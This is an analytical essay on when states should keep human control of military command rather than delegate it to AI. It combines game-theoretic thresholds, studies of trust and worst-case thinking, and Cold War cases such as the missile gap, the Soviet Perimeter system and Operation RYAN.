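Yoder and Haynes measured how often people refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would earn them more. Their 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played at a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer made each player "benign" (security-seeking) or "hostile" (exploiting) and told both players the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played an opening round and then a main round, to test Kydd's question of whether a modest first step can build trust. Yoder and Haynes worked out when a benign player would have done better to cooperate in the opening round, given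 how the other players actually behaved. Under those conditions, benign players refused 43.4 per cent of the time. In one version, with a two-in-three chance of a benign partner, cooperating at the start was worth $0.91 on average and refusing was worth $0.65.

If a security-seeking B holds back 56.6 per cent of the time, as those players did, and an exploiting B never does, A would have to be 88 per cent sure that B was security-seeking before restraint became its better choice. If a security-seeking B held back less than half the time, even complete trust in B's intentions would not be enough. The players were students with a dollar at stake, not military planners, and Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers may reason better. Still, an adviser who is 70 per cent sure that B is security-seeking should put the chance that B keeps its officers in charge below 70 per cent.

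### Changing one number at a time

Each row below starts from the values in the first table and changes only one thing about A's position.

| What changes for a security-seeking A | P - S | R - T | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Being the only restrained side costs 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Being the only restrained side costs 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Automating alone is worth 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
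| Automating brings an expected accident cost of 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Automating brings an expected accident cost of 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A might lose 3 by starting slowly if its aircraft stand on two airfields and its missiles are in fixed positions that B can find. If B's software attacks while A's officers are still reading reports, A may have little left to command, so it needs to be 75 per cent confident before it holds back. With dispersed aircraft and submarines safe at sea, A might lose only 0.25 and need only 20 per cent confidence. B is the same in both rows, and A knows no more about B's command posts. The difference puts a number on Jervis's point about how much a state can bear to lose. It also means that A can lower the confidence it needs by protecting its own forces, even when B refuses every inspection.

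When the prize for automating alone rises to 1.5, A needs more confidence to show restraint. At 2 the threshold reaches 1, and above 2 A is an exploiting state. A security-seeking government could therefore become an exploiting one without changing its aims, if its generals became convinced that a fast headquarters wins wars outright.

The expected loss from accidents is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage, so a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 40 units of damage gives an expected loss of 0.4. A bears this loss whenever it automates, which lowers both T and P by 0.4 and the threshold to 0.3. If the expected loss is 1, automating against an automated B leaves A at -1, the same as keeping its officers in charge. A then loses nothing by restraint even if B has automated, so it needs no trust. If the expected loss is above 1, the threshold is negative, and A should keep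 human control even with proof that B has automated.

In that last case, A can do without trust whenever its expected loss from accidents with its own system is at least as great as its loss from being the slower side. An expected accident loss of 0.25 would be enough for the state with submarines safe at sea, but the state with two airfields would need a loss of 3. Only accidents that A's own system adds should count, because A runs any risk of B's system starting a war by mistake whatever it does about its own headquarters.

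Judging the harm from accidents requires evidence about how such systems fail, and people who build them and people who distrust them will reach very different estimates.

### What it costs to assume the worst

Suppose B keeps human control with probability 0.8. A state that knew this and held back would average 0.8 × 2 - 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. A state that assumed B had delegated would automate and average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The worst-case assumption lowers its average payoff by 0.6, or more than two fifths.

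People who recommend assuming that B has automated tend to describe the assumption as insurance. It does prevent a loss of 1 in the two cases out of ten in which B has automated, but it causes a loss of 1 in the other eight, because A gives up human control for nothing. That loss is easy to overlook because no enemy inflicts it.

Misplaced trust can do just as much harm. If B restrains with probability 0.3, A averages -0.1 by holding back and 0.3 by automating, so trusting B leaves A 0.4 worse off. Assuming the worst would lead A to the right decision here, but A should automate because the probability that B restrains is below A's threshold, not because B has certainly delegated.

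A state with more to lose from being the only restrained side has less room for error in judging its rival. If restraining alone has a payoff of -3 and B restrains with probability 0.8, holding back averages 1.0 and automating averages 0.8, so restraint is still the better choice. If the true probability were 0.7, automating would be better, averaging 0.7 against 0.5 for holding back. Few intelligence services could estimate the probability precisely enough to tell 0.8 from 0.7.

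If national defeat counts as -100 rather than -1 or -3, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the worst-case assumption is nearly correct as arithmetic. But a command system can start a war by mistake as well as lose one by being slow, so an accidental nuclear exchange would have to go into the same table with a similar loss. If the expected loss from accidents were also 100, the threshold would be 0. An adviser who enters a catastrophe in only one row has settled the answer in advance, as Nicholson did with his railway. Theorists separately dispute whether a state is nonetheless obliged to assume the worst because it can never know enough about its rivals.

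The sums so far include only A's losses. If B was restrained, A's decision to automate lowers B's payoff from 2 to -1. B will soon automate too, leaving both with 0 when both could have had 2.

### How fear spreads when thresholds are private

So far, A has been uncertain only about what B wants. In practice A would not know B's threshold either, because only B's own staff know how long B's forces could hold out or how far B's generals trust their software.

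*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that this further doubt can be enough to destroy restraint. In its model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons, and each alone knows what building would cost it. Nearly every possible government would prefer that neither side build, but a very few would build regardless because it costs them so little. A government almost that eager would hold back if it were sure of its rival, but it builds because there is a small chance that the rival is one of the few. A slightly less eager government then has to worry about both kinds of rival, so it builds too, which gives the next more reason to build. For some distributions of costs, every government builds, even if the chance that either one wanted to build regardless is close to zero.

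A simplified example with invented numbers applies that argument to AI in command. States A and B each know only that the other's threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1.1. Since no probability is higher than 1, a state with a threshold above 1 automates whatever it expects its rival to do, and is an exploiting state. Such thresholds take up 0.1 of a range 0.9 wide, so the chance that the other state is an exploiting state is 11 per cent.

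A therefore knows that the chance of B holding back is at most 89 per cent. If A's own threshold is 0.95, A automates, as does every other state with a threshold above 0.89. Together with the exploiting states, these make up 23 per cent. The chance of meeting a restrained rival is now at most 77 per cent, so every state with a threshold above 0.77 automates too, and the share that automates rises to 37 per cent. The table continues the calculation and adds a second case in which thresholds are spread evenly from -0.4 to 1.1.

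| Step in the reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that automates, thresholds 0.2 to 1.1 (%) | 11 | 23 | 37 | 52 | 69 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Share that automates, thresholds -0.4 to 1.1 (%) | 7 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

These seven steps don't have to wait for events, because a government can take fright before any other has automated. A well-trained staff could work through all seven in an afternoon and conclude that it should automate right away.

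The two cases differ in how many governments automate in response to each increase in fear. In the first, the thresholds span a range of 0.9, so each additional percentage point of rivals that automate pushes another 1.11 points of governments past their thresholds. Each step is larger than the last, and the process continues until every government has automated. In the second, the thresholds span a range of 1.5, so each additional point pushes only two thirds of a point of governments past their thresholds. The steps shrink, and the share that automates settles at 20 per cent.

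The second range is wider because it includes governments with thresholds below zero, about 27 per cent of the total. These governments would keep their officers in charge even if they were certain their rival had automated, perhaps because they consider their own software more dangerous than the enemy's speed. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model has no such governments. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) analyses an even spread of costs with and without them, and calls them "dominant strategy doves". Without doves the fear spreads to every government, but a small share of doves is enough to stop it partway. If the lowest threshold in the illustration were -0.1, only 8 per cent of governments would be doves, and the share that automates would stop at 50 per cent.

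In the first case, 89 per cent of the possible Bs are security-seeking, so A's trust in B is 0.89, far above the threshold of 1/2 from the first table. If every security-seeking state were known to have that threshold, both states could hold back. Both automate because neither knows how nervous the other is. A's government should therefore want to know how nervous B is, as well as whether B's intentions are peaceful.

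The complete loss of human control in the illustration depends on how governments' thresholds are distributed. Suppose 11 per cent of governments are exploiting and all the others have thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Then an 89 per cent chance of a restrained rival satisfies every security-seeking government, and the process stops at its first step. Under Baliga and Sjöström's general condition, too, fear spreads to everyone only if there are enough governments at each point to frighten those just beyond them, so a gap near the top is enough to stop it. The illustration shows that human control can be lost completely even when nearly all states want to keep it, but it cannot show how likely that is, because nobody has data on how real governments are distributed.

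This kind of contagion also requires doubt on both sides. If A's threshold were publicly known to be 0.5, B could work out that A had good reason to hold back, because A faces an 89 per cent chance of a restrained rival. Every security-seeking B could then hold back as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove a similar point for arms races. A would still need a credible way to make its threshold known, and whether talk can do that is a harder question.

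### What the model leaves out

In the game, a state either automates or does not, but real headquarters can choose among several levels between software that advises and software that acts alone. A could let its system fire interceptors at incoming missiles and leave every decision to attack with its officers. If that cut the loss from a slow start from 1 to 0.25, A's threshold for keeping the rest in human hands would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. But delegating in steps can also hide a spiral. A state that replaces human approval with a human veto for air defence, then for ships in one strait, then for all ships, may never face a single decision large enough for anyone to make this calculation.

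The game also assumes that both sides choose once, without seeing each other's choice. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one side moves first and the other watches, sometimes mistaking restraint for aggression. With the payoffs in the first table, if B sees A's choice clearly and matches it, A's threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/3, because A can no longer gain an advantage by automating. If B mistakes restraint for automation one time in three, the threshold is back at 1/2. Above that error rate, being watched makes restraint harder, and if B is wrong half the time the threshold is 2/3. The model also assumes that the watcher always recognises aggression, which is more plausible for tanks than for software. If A's delegation and A's restraint look the same to B, B learns nothing by watching, and the two are back in the original game.

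In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, the outcome depends on whether a mistake is public. If both sides can see that B has misread A, two well-meaning states eventually settle into peace, because A understands why B has turned hostile and waits for B to see its restraint correctly. If only B knows what B saw, a single misreading at the start can trap them in hostility for good. B thinks A has automated and automates in reply. A doesn't know that B was replying to something, so it takes B for an exploiting state. The trap can occur even if misreadings are very rare, since the rarer they are, the more reasonable it is for A to believe what it sees. The proof assumes that both sides care only about the present round, and a state that valued the future might take a risk to find out whether its rival was really hostile. Still, the trap closely resembles the situation of two headquarters that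 cannot see inside each other.

With more than two states the threshold is harder to meet. Suppose A has several rivals, each of which restrains with probability 0.8 independently of the others, and one automated enemy is enough to inflict the full harm of being slow. The chance that all of them restrain is 0.64 with two rivals, 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four, so if A's threshold lies between 0.41 and 0.51, it would hold back against three rivals but automate against four. This may overstate the problem, since rivals are seldom all at war with A at once, and A may have allies. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, note that defensive alliances can balance an aggressor but that alliances can also be offensive and destabilising. An ally with slow, human-run headquarters might reassure A's rivals but also press A to make up for the lost speed.

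Their survey, like the models here, mostly treats each state as a single decision-maker. Within one state, a ministry that wants restraint and an air force that does not would have different payoffs and thresholds, and B would have to guess which would prevail.

The model's hardest flaw to fix is that nobody can measure its inputs. No study will establish that the loss from being the slower side is 3 rather than 0.25, or that B restrains with probability 0.8. The model is still usable because A needs only the ratio of two losses, the loss from being the only restrained side and the loss from automating needlessly. If B restrains with probability p, A does better by restraining as long as the first loss is less than p / (1 - p) times the second. That limit is 1.5 times when p is 0.6, four times at 0.8, and nine times at 0.9.

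Suppose A's analysts put the probability that B keeps humans in control somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. If A's planners think that being caught out would be about as bad as giving up human control for nothing, A should hold back at any estimate in that range. If they think it would be twenty times as bad, A should not hold back in its present position at any estimate in the range. If they think it would be around four or five times as bad, the decision depends on what B is doing, and A has to learn more about B or find a way to make a slow start less dangerous.

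## Is it right to assume the worst?

An adviser in state A may put the chance that state B keeps humans in command between 0.6 and 0.9. Colleagues may reply that this estimate doesn't matter, because unless A can rule out that B has delegated command to AI, it must act as though B certainly has. Political scientists have debated this worst-case assumption for decades, and Cold War governments relied on it often enough that declassified records show some of the results.

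### The case for it

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Like Herz, he starts from the lack of any authority above states, and adds that every great power has some means of hurting the others. None can be certain that another will not use those means, because nobody can observe leaders' intentions, which can change quickly. Mearsheimer concludes that a great power should gain strength whenever it safely can, even at the expense of neighbours that seem friendly.

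Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, put more weight on the future. A government may be sure of its rival's present leaders but not know who will succeed them. By Yoder and Haynes's summary, he holds that a state must treat others as certainly hostile, because even a remote chance of exploitation is too dangerous to accept.

Sebastian Rosato took the strongest position on whether evidence can reveal a state's intentions. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it wants. In a later book, Rosato examined pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War. He found that they still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage.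 He accepts that this is dangerous. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on his article, says that great powers that arm out of uncertainty set off "dangerous action-reaction spirals". Showing that the worst-case assumption causes spirals therefore doesn't refute him, since he thinks states have no better choice.

The argument for assuming the worst applies well to AI in command, because state A can see so little of how its rival B makes decisions. If the opening hours decide the war, A cannot recover from wrongly trusting B. But if A wrongly distrusts B and hands decisions to AI, it can in principle return them to its officers the next year. On this view, a cautious government should always prefer to err by distrusting its rival, because it can correct that mistake.

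### Possibility and probability

Realists do not all accept this reasoning. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks 1997) divides them into two camps. One holds that states act on the possibility of conflict, so they always assume the worst. The other expects states to act on how probable an attack is. If the first camp were right, governments would put military readiness ahead of the economy every year, since an attack is always possible, but most do not. Britain does not prepare for a French nuclear attack, although France has the missiles to carry one out. Allies do still watch each other, as Rosato could answer, but watching an ally does not mean treating its attack as certain.

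Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who both replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015), had already raised a logical objection in their own books. Mearsheimer's theory assumes that states are rational, and a rational state uses whatever information it has. If B does something that an exploiting state would be less likely to do, A has to become at least slightly more confident that B isn't one, so it can't keep assuming the worst. Yoder and Haynes make the same objection and call the theory "demonstrably incoherent" as an account of rational states, though it may still describe how real leaders behave.

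Under the payoffs of the earlier game, ignoring evidence about B can lead A to the wrong choice. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B keeps human control, below the 50 per cent A needs to trust it. Then a cable fault cuts B's command software off from its forces during an exercise. A's analysts think B's units would go on receiving sensible orders in 80 per cent of such cases if officers normally made the decisions, but in only 30 per cent if software did. If sensible orders keep coming, the probability that B keeps human control rises to 64 per cent, so A should hold back from automating. If the orders stop, it falls to 16 per cent, and A should automate.

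| What A does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Keeps human control whatever it sees | 0.20 |
| Automates whatever it sees | 0.40 |
| Watches the exercise and follows the evidence | 0.54 |

The state that assumes the worst gets 0.40. It loses 0.14 by deciding in advance to ignore whatever it sees. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability using evidence, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero. A state that really gave B no chance of being restrained could therefore never learn otherwise, even from a perfect inspection.

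These gains shrink as the evidence gets weaker. If B's units would behave the same way whether officers or software were in charge, there would be nothing to learn from watching the exercise. Pessimists argue that reassuring evidence is weak for a structural reason, which Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". A frightened state dares not try restraint risky enough to convince a rival, and an exploiting state can easily imitate restraint that carries no risk. Kydd answers that some step in between always exists, because an exploiting state gives up a gain by cooperating and a security-seeking state does not. One formal model supports the pessimists, but Yoder and Haynes point out that its states can communicate only through statements that require no sacrifice. Public pledges of human control are close to such statements, so the worst-case assumption is better justified where governments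 offer nothing else.

The argument from irreversible loss also leaves out accidental war, which is as irreversible as defeat. Even without an accident, A may find it hard to go back to human control once its officers have lost practice and B has automated in response.

### Planning for the worst and acting on it

Much of the appeal of assuming the worst comes from confusing planning for it with acting on it. A state plans for the worst when it works out how it would respond if its rival had delegated command to AI, and makes sure it could. It acts on the worst when it carries out that response now. A state can rehearse a war against a machine-speed opponent every year while its officers keep making the decisions. If the rival turns out to be restrained, the state has lost some time and money on rehearsals, but if it has already handed its decisions to software, it has lost the human control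 it was trying to protect.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The centre existed because Soviet planners took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously, but Petrov reported a false alarm. He could not rule out an attack, but he judged it improbable because, as he later explained, nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

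Planning can also gradually turn into action. A written plan commits nobody, but hardware built as a hedge can frighten the other side and gain supporters at home, whatever its designers intended. American missile forecasts after 1957 led the United States to build such a hedge.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles the Soviets would soon have. Declassified estimates show that the agencies' forecasts for 1961 shrank as that year approached.

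| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or believed ready in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | About 500, by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by the middle of the year, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four missiles ready to fire at its only operational base. The early forecasters had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the government gave them the highest priority, and politicians took the answer as a prediction of how many they would produce. In Brooks's terms, they mistook the possible for the probable. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". The armed services' own interests also affected the estimates. In August 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own,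 gave the highest figure for 1961, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to look stronger than he was, and for a few years he succeeded. A government today could exaggerate the speed of its automated command for the same reason, so even if it says it has handed decisions to machines, its rival cannot safely treat that as proof.

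Photographs from the first American spy satellites ended the argument about numbers, but the United States kept building missiles. *The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) cites a 1962 memorandum to Kennedy in which senior defence and intelligence officials judged the Soviet Union militarily inferior in almost any way a war might start, but also warned of Soviet missile submarines, missile defences and possible weapons in space. The Kennedy administration and its successor eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles.

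Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen most of the build-up, explained it to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union intended to use its full capacity to build missiles. But planners had to prepare for "the worst plausible case", so the United States greatly expanded its own arsenal. With better information, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He added that a build-up by either side, offensive or defensive, necessarily provoked a reaction from the other, and that this fed the arms race. He then announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence against China.

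McNamara called the 1961 decision necessary given what officials knew at the time. That is a fair defence of insurance, but it doesn't settle how much was enough. By saying "plausible", he also ruled out some possibilities as too unlikely. Officials sometimes underestimated the Soviet Union too. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from 1962 onwards with what the Soviet Union had deployed and found that most had been too low. Some officials who had once been too frightened may have overcorrected.

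The mistaken US forecast of a missile gap lasted about four years, until satellite photographs allowed analysts to count Soviet launchers. Satellites cannot photograph AI's role in military command, so a mistaken forecast about it could last much longer.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", is the nearest precedent for delegating strategic command to a machine. Its designers wanted a way to respond if an enemy strike killed the leaders before they could give an order, a problem that worries military planners today.

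American missile submarines could fire from close to the Soviet coast, which left Moscow only minutes of warning. American planners had watched the Soviet Union dig deep shelters for its leaders and suspected it meant to fight and survive a nuclear war. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to attacking the Soviet leadership and its command posts. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officers believed these could reach Moscow in under ten minutes, although Washington maintained their range was too short. Both moves sharpened an existing fear, but neither can have been the original reason for Perimeter, because the Soviet government had ordered work on it in 1974.

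In November 1984 Perimeter's engineers launched a command rocket, which radioed a launch signal to an ICBM at another site, and the ICBM took off. The system went on duty in January 1985. The American journalist David Hoffman described how it worked in a 2009 book, relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on it.

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
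|---|---|
| Switch the system on in a crisis, and so give permission in advance | The top leadership or the General Staff |
| Look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | Sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure |
| Check whether the General Staff can still communicate | Automatic equipment |
| Launch the command rockets if all three conditions hold | A few duty officers in a deep bunker |
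| Pass the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces | The command rockets, by radio as they fly over the country |
| Fire the missiles | Receivers at the silos, without their crews |

According to Yarynich, leaders had to turn the system on and officers had to carry out the launch. He said the designers considered a version without officers, but the military rejected it. Other former officials told American interviewers in the 1990s that the sensors could trigger a launch by themselves, so the officers' exact role is still disputed. Even on Yarynich's account, the officers would have had little basis for refusing. They would have known that their leaders had turned the system on, that nobody was answering, and that bombs had gone off. Whether this was human control depends on whether someone with so little information could really have decided otherwise, when their superiors had made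 most of the decision hours or days earlier.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader with an uncertain warning of attack had to choose between launching at once and risking the loss of any chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the missiles were real. The leadership could therefore plan for the worst case without acting as though it had arrived. But turning the system on in a crisis removed a safeguard when sensors and communications were most likely to fail.

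Secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent, because a threat of automatic retaliation deters only an enemy that knows about it. The American public learned of the system in October 1993, when Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described it in the New York Times. Several senior American officials of the 1980s later told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that they had never heard of it. An American planner who believed that a strike on Moscow would prevent retaliation would have been wrong, and the Soviet government had said nothing to correct that belief.

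Because Perimeter was secret, Washington also had no known Soviet system to match. An American adviser who assumed in 1985 that Soviet command was partly automatic would have been right, but automating American command in response would still have been a mistake. Perimeter was slow by design and could fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so it gave Moscow no head start in a war. The United States kept people in its own chain of command with no visible loss. ChinaTalk's introduction to its discussion of AI and nuclear weapons likewise presents an automated nuclear chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States does not. The precedent is less relevant to conventional command, where automation might well bring speed, but it does show that a state should ask what a rival gains from delegation before copying it.

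### Operation RYAN

While engineers were testing Perimeter, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was looking abroad for signs of a nuclear attack. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced RYAN, a joint operation with military intelligence named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

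Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow told its officers to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, and to look for signs that church leaders and bankers had been warned. It also told them to watch for blood drives and report the price paid to donors, apparently not knowing that British donors were unpaid. According to Gordievsky, many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow treated the reports as evidence and asked for more.

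A KGB computer model contributed as well. According to a review for President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisory board, completed in 1990 and declassified in 2015, it compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 pieces of data. The model set American strength at 100, and Soviet officials thought they were safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 it put Soviet strength at 45. Frightened people had chosen the model's weights, so the score was less precise than it looked.

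Accounts differ on how close the fear came to causing a war. The 1990 review concluded that American actions, including the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, might have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, working from Eastern bloc archives, argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise and that RYAN was still far from fully working. American intelligence analysts concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and the 1990 review criticised them for being too sure. Ronald Reagan had been less certain, writing in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets were "paranoid about being attacked" and that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it.

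No record shows that a RYAN report changed the design of Perimeter, on which work had begun seven years earlier. But both came from the same fear, and reports that confirmed it are unlikely to have weakened the case for Perimeter. RYAN also matters for AI because its method is easy to automate. Software could search for thousands of warning signs in the time a KGB officer needed to count a row of windows, and if it looked only for signs of attack, it would find some every day.

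### When suspicion is justified

Perimeter is also evidence for the pessimists, since Moscow kept a partly automatic command system hidden for eight years. The Soviet Union also cheated on a treaty, secretly expanding its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. An adviser who was certain that the Soviet Union would keep its promises would have been as wrong as the missile-gap forecasters, and possibly wrong for longer.

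These cases justify looking hard and keeping a reserve in case the evidence misleads, but not assuming that the rival has no chance of showing restraint. A government that has caught its rival cheating should lower its estimate of the rival's restraint, and lower it further if the cheating resembled what it now suspects. It should then weigh the new estimate against the consequences of being wrong. Concealment shows only that a rival has something to hide. The Soviet Union hid its weakness in ICBMs as carefully as it hid Perimeter.

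### Why people lean towards the worst case

Pomeroy, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, tested whether feeling powerful increases worst-case thinking. If such thinking came only from a lack of information, stronger and better-informed states would do less of it.

In July 2021 he asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use its weapons against them. Half read that their country was much more powerful and that a strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the programme. The others read that the two countries were about equal and that a strike had a 10 per cent chance of working. Although the stated danger was the same, those who imagined leading the powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from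 0 to 10, and their support for a strike was 0.26 points higher.

A second experiment, in May 2024, involved 1,434 adults in the United States and added a group leading a weak country. The effects below are the differences between the group leading a powerful country and the group leading a weak one.

| Statement or measure | Scale | Effect of being powerful |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | +0.24 |
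| Other countries nearby will soon seek nuclear weapons | 7 points | +0.15 |
| The situation is urgent | 7 points | +0.37 |
| Confidence in one's own threat assessment | 10 points | +0.45 |
| Better to take risky military action now | 7 points | +0.96 |
| Support for a preventive strike | 10 points | +1.21 |

The effects on how people saw the neighbour are small, around a quarter of a point. The effects on what they wanted to do about it are much larger but hard to interpret, since a strike that will probably succeed is more attractive than one that will probably fail. Pomeroy thinks power makes people rely on gut feeling, and that this explains the rise in perceived threat. One of his three measures of gut feeling is the statement about risky action, which someone with a 90 per cent chance of success might endorse after careful thought. The answers about urgency and confidence are better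 evidence for his explanation.

Pomeroy also reports that power increased the weight of people's earlier beliefs about foreign hostility, but the Beijing figures in his supplementary appendix (2024) are puzzling. On the scale as he describes it, people in both groups who believed other countries were hostile gave lower threat ratings than people who did not, and power only narrowed the difference. An adviser should not rely much on that part of the argument.

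Evidence from real officials agrees with the experiments but cannot prove causation. Pomeroy reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, about two fifths of whom worked on foreign policy or security. Those with a stronger sense of Russian power were more likely to see the United States as a threat, with the odds roughly doubling for each unit on his index. They also rated NATO and Ukraine as more threatening, by 0.18 on five-point scales. In 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, words about American strength appeared closer to words about Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese threats than words about American weakness did. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and in one, people in the stronger position saw less threat. RYAN also fits Pomeroy's account poorly, because Soviet alarm grew while the KGB's own model showed the Soviet Union falling behind.

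Time pressure has a similar effect, and a commander in a machine-speed war will have little time. In August 2023 Pomeroy asked 984 American adults to play the president and consider Chinese exercises near Taiwan. Half had 20 seconds to answer. They rated China as a serious threat 0.23 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other half did, and their belief in its aggressive intentions was 0.18 points higher.

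*Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,253 American adults considered a crisis where a weaker state without nuclear weapons had massed troops on its neighbour's border. One group had 15 seconds to choose between diplomacy and airstrikes. The other had to wait at least 30 seconds and was told to weigh the options. The predicted share choosing airstrikes was 28 per cent in the hurried group and 21 per cent in the slower one. The experiment cannot separate the effect of hurrying one group from that of telling the other to think. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a quick, angry response helped our ancestors deter attackers, but a leaning towards firmness is less obviously useful to an officer who has ninety seconds to judge a machine's proposal to attack.

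Apart from the Russian elites, all these participants were members of the public answering questions online. Real commanders have training and staff, but their institutions have biases too. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge their adversaries, finds that intelligence agencies tend to concentrate on military capabilities, which they are organised to count, while political leaders tend to concentrate on their own impressions of the other side's leaders. An agency that counts computers will see B's hardware long before it notices that B's officers often reject the machine's proposals. Reassuring evidence may also fail to persuade the people who are most worried. In *Price of Peace*, a 2020 experimental study, the people who changed their minds after a costly peaceful gesture were mostly those who had been least worried to begin with.

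Career incentives can also push analysts to assume the worst. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals about China and interviewed more than 50. They found more variety of opinion than critics of Washington expect, but about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure, and many described "groupthink" or "hawkflation". Analysts may lose their jobs over a false reassurance, whereas a false warning is seen as prudent.

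### Questions for a worst-case estimate

An adviser who receives an estimate that B has delegated command can ask its authors the following:

1. Does it describe what B could do or what B is doing? The first missile-gap forecasts answered the former question, and Washington read them as an answer to the latter.
2. How probable is it, as a number, and does anyone in the building put it lower? Wide disagreement, like the range of 50 to 200 in August 1960, is useful information that an agreed text can hide.
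3. What would B gain by delegating in this way? A system like Perimeter and a system that launches attacks within seconds call for different replies.
4. What happens if the estimate is wrong and A acts on it? The answer should include accidents with A's own system and B's likely response.
5. Who benefits if the figure is high?
6. How long did the authors have, and could they take another week?
7. What would A expect to see if B were restrained, and has anyone looked for it?

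The last question matters most, because an estimate can reach a point where no evidence could lower it. In 1976 the CIA invited a group of outside critics, known as Team B, to reassess Soviet strategy. They found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without relying on sound. They thought this hard to understand and suggested that the navy might already have deployed one, treating the missing evidence as a reason for greater alarm.

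Other signs are easier to spot over several years. Analysts postpone the predicted date of the danger each time it arrives but keep the prediction. Collectors have a list of evidence that would confirm the threat but no list of evidence against it, as in RYAN. Analysts treat a rival's refusal of inspection as a sign of guilt and its consent as a trick. If A's intelligence service would reach the same conclusion either way, A gains nothing from monitoring whether B allows inspection.

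## Telling a spiral from a build-up with other causes

Suppose A's analysts correctly find that B is using more AI in its command posts every year. To choose the right response, A's government also needs to know why. If B is afraid of A, A can slow B down by making itself less threatening. If B means to take the disputed strait, A's caution makes that easier. If B's army cannot recruit enough staff officers, B will keep buying AI software whatever A does.

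### Three explanations for the same purchases

In the spiral model, B builds up out of fear. It expects an attack, or believes A has already handed its decisions to software, and does not want to be the slower side. In the deterrence model, B builds up out of ambition, because it wants something it could take more easily with a faster headquarters. But B may also have reasons that have little to do with A.

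Jamming is the clearest of these. In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, calls broken communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a drone that has lost contact with its controllers either carries on by itself or becomes useless. A forward headquarters that expects to lose touch with the capital has a similar reason to let software make more decisions locally. Enemy jamming creates these reasons for autonomy whether the enemy's own orders come from people or machines.

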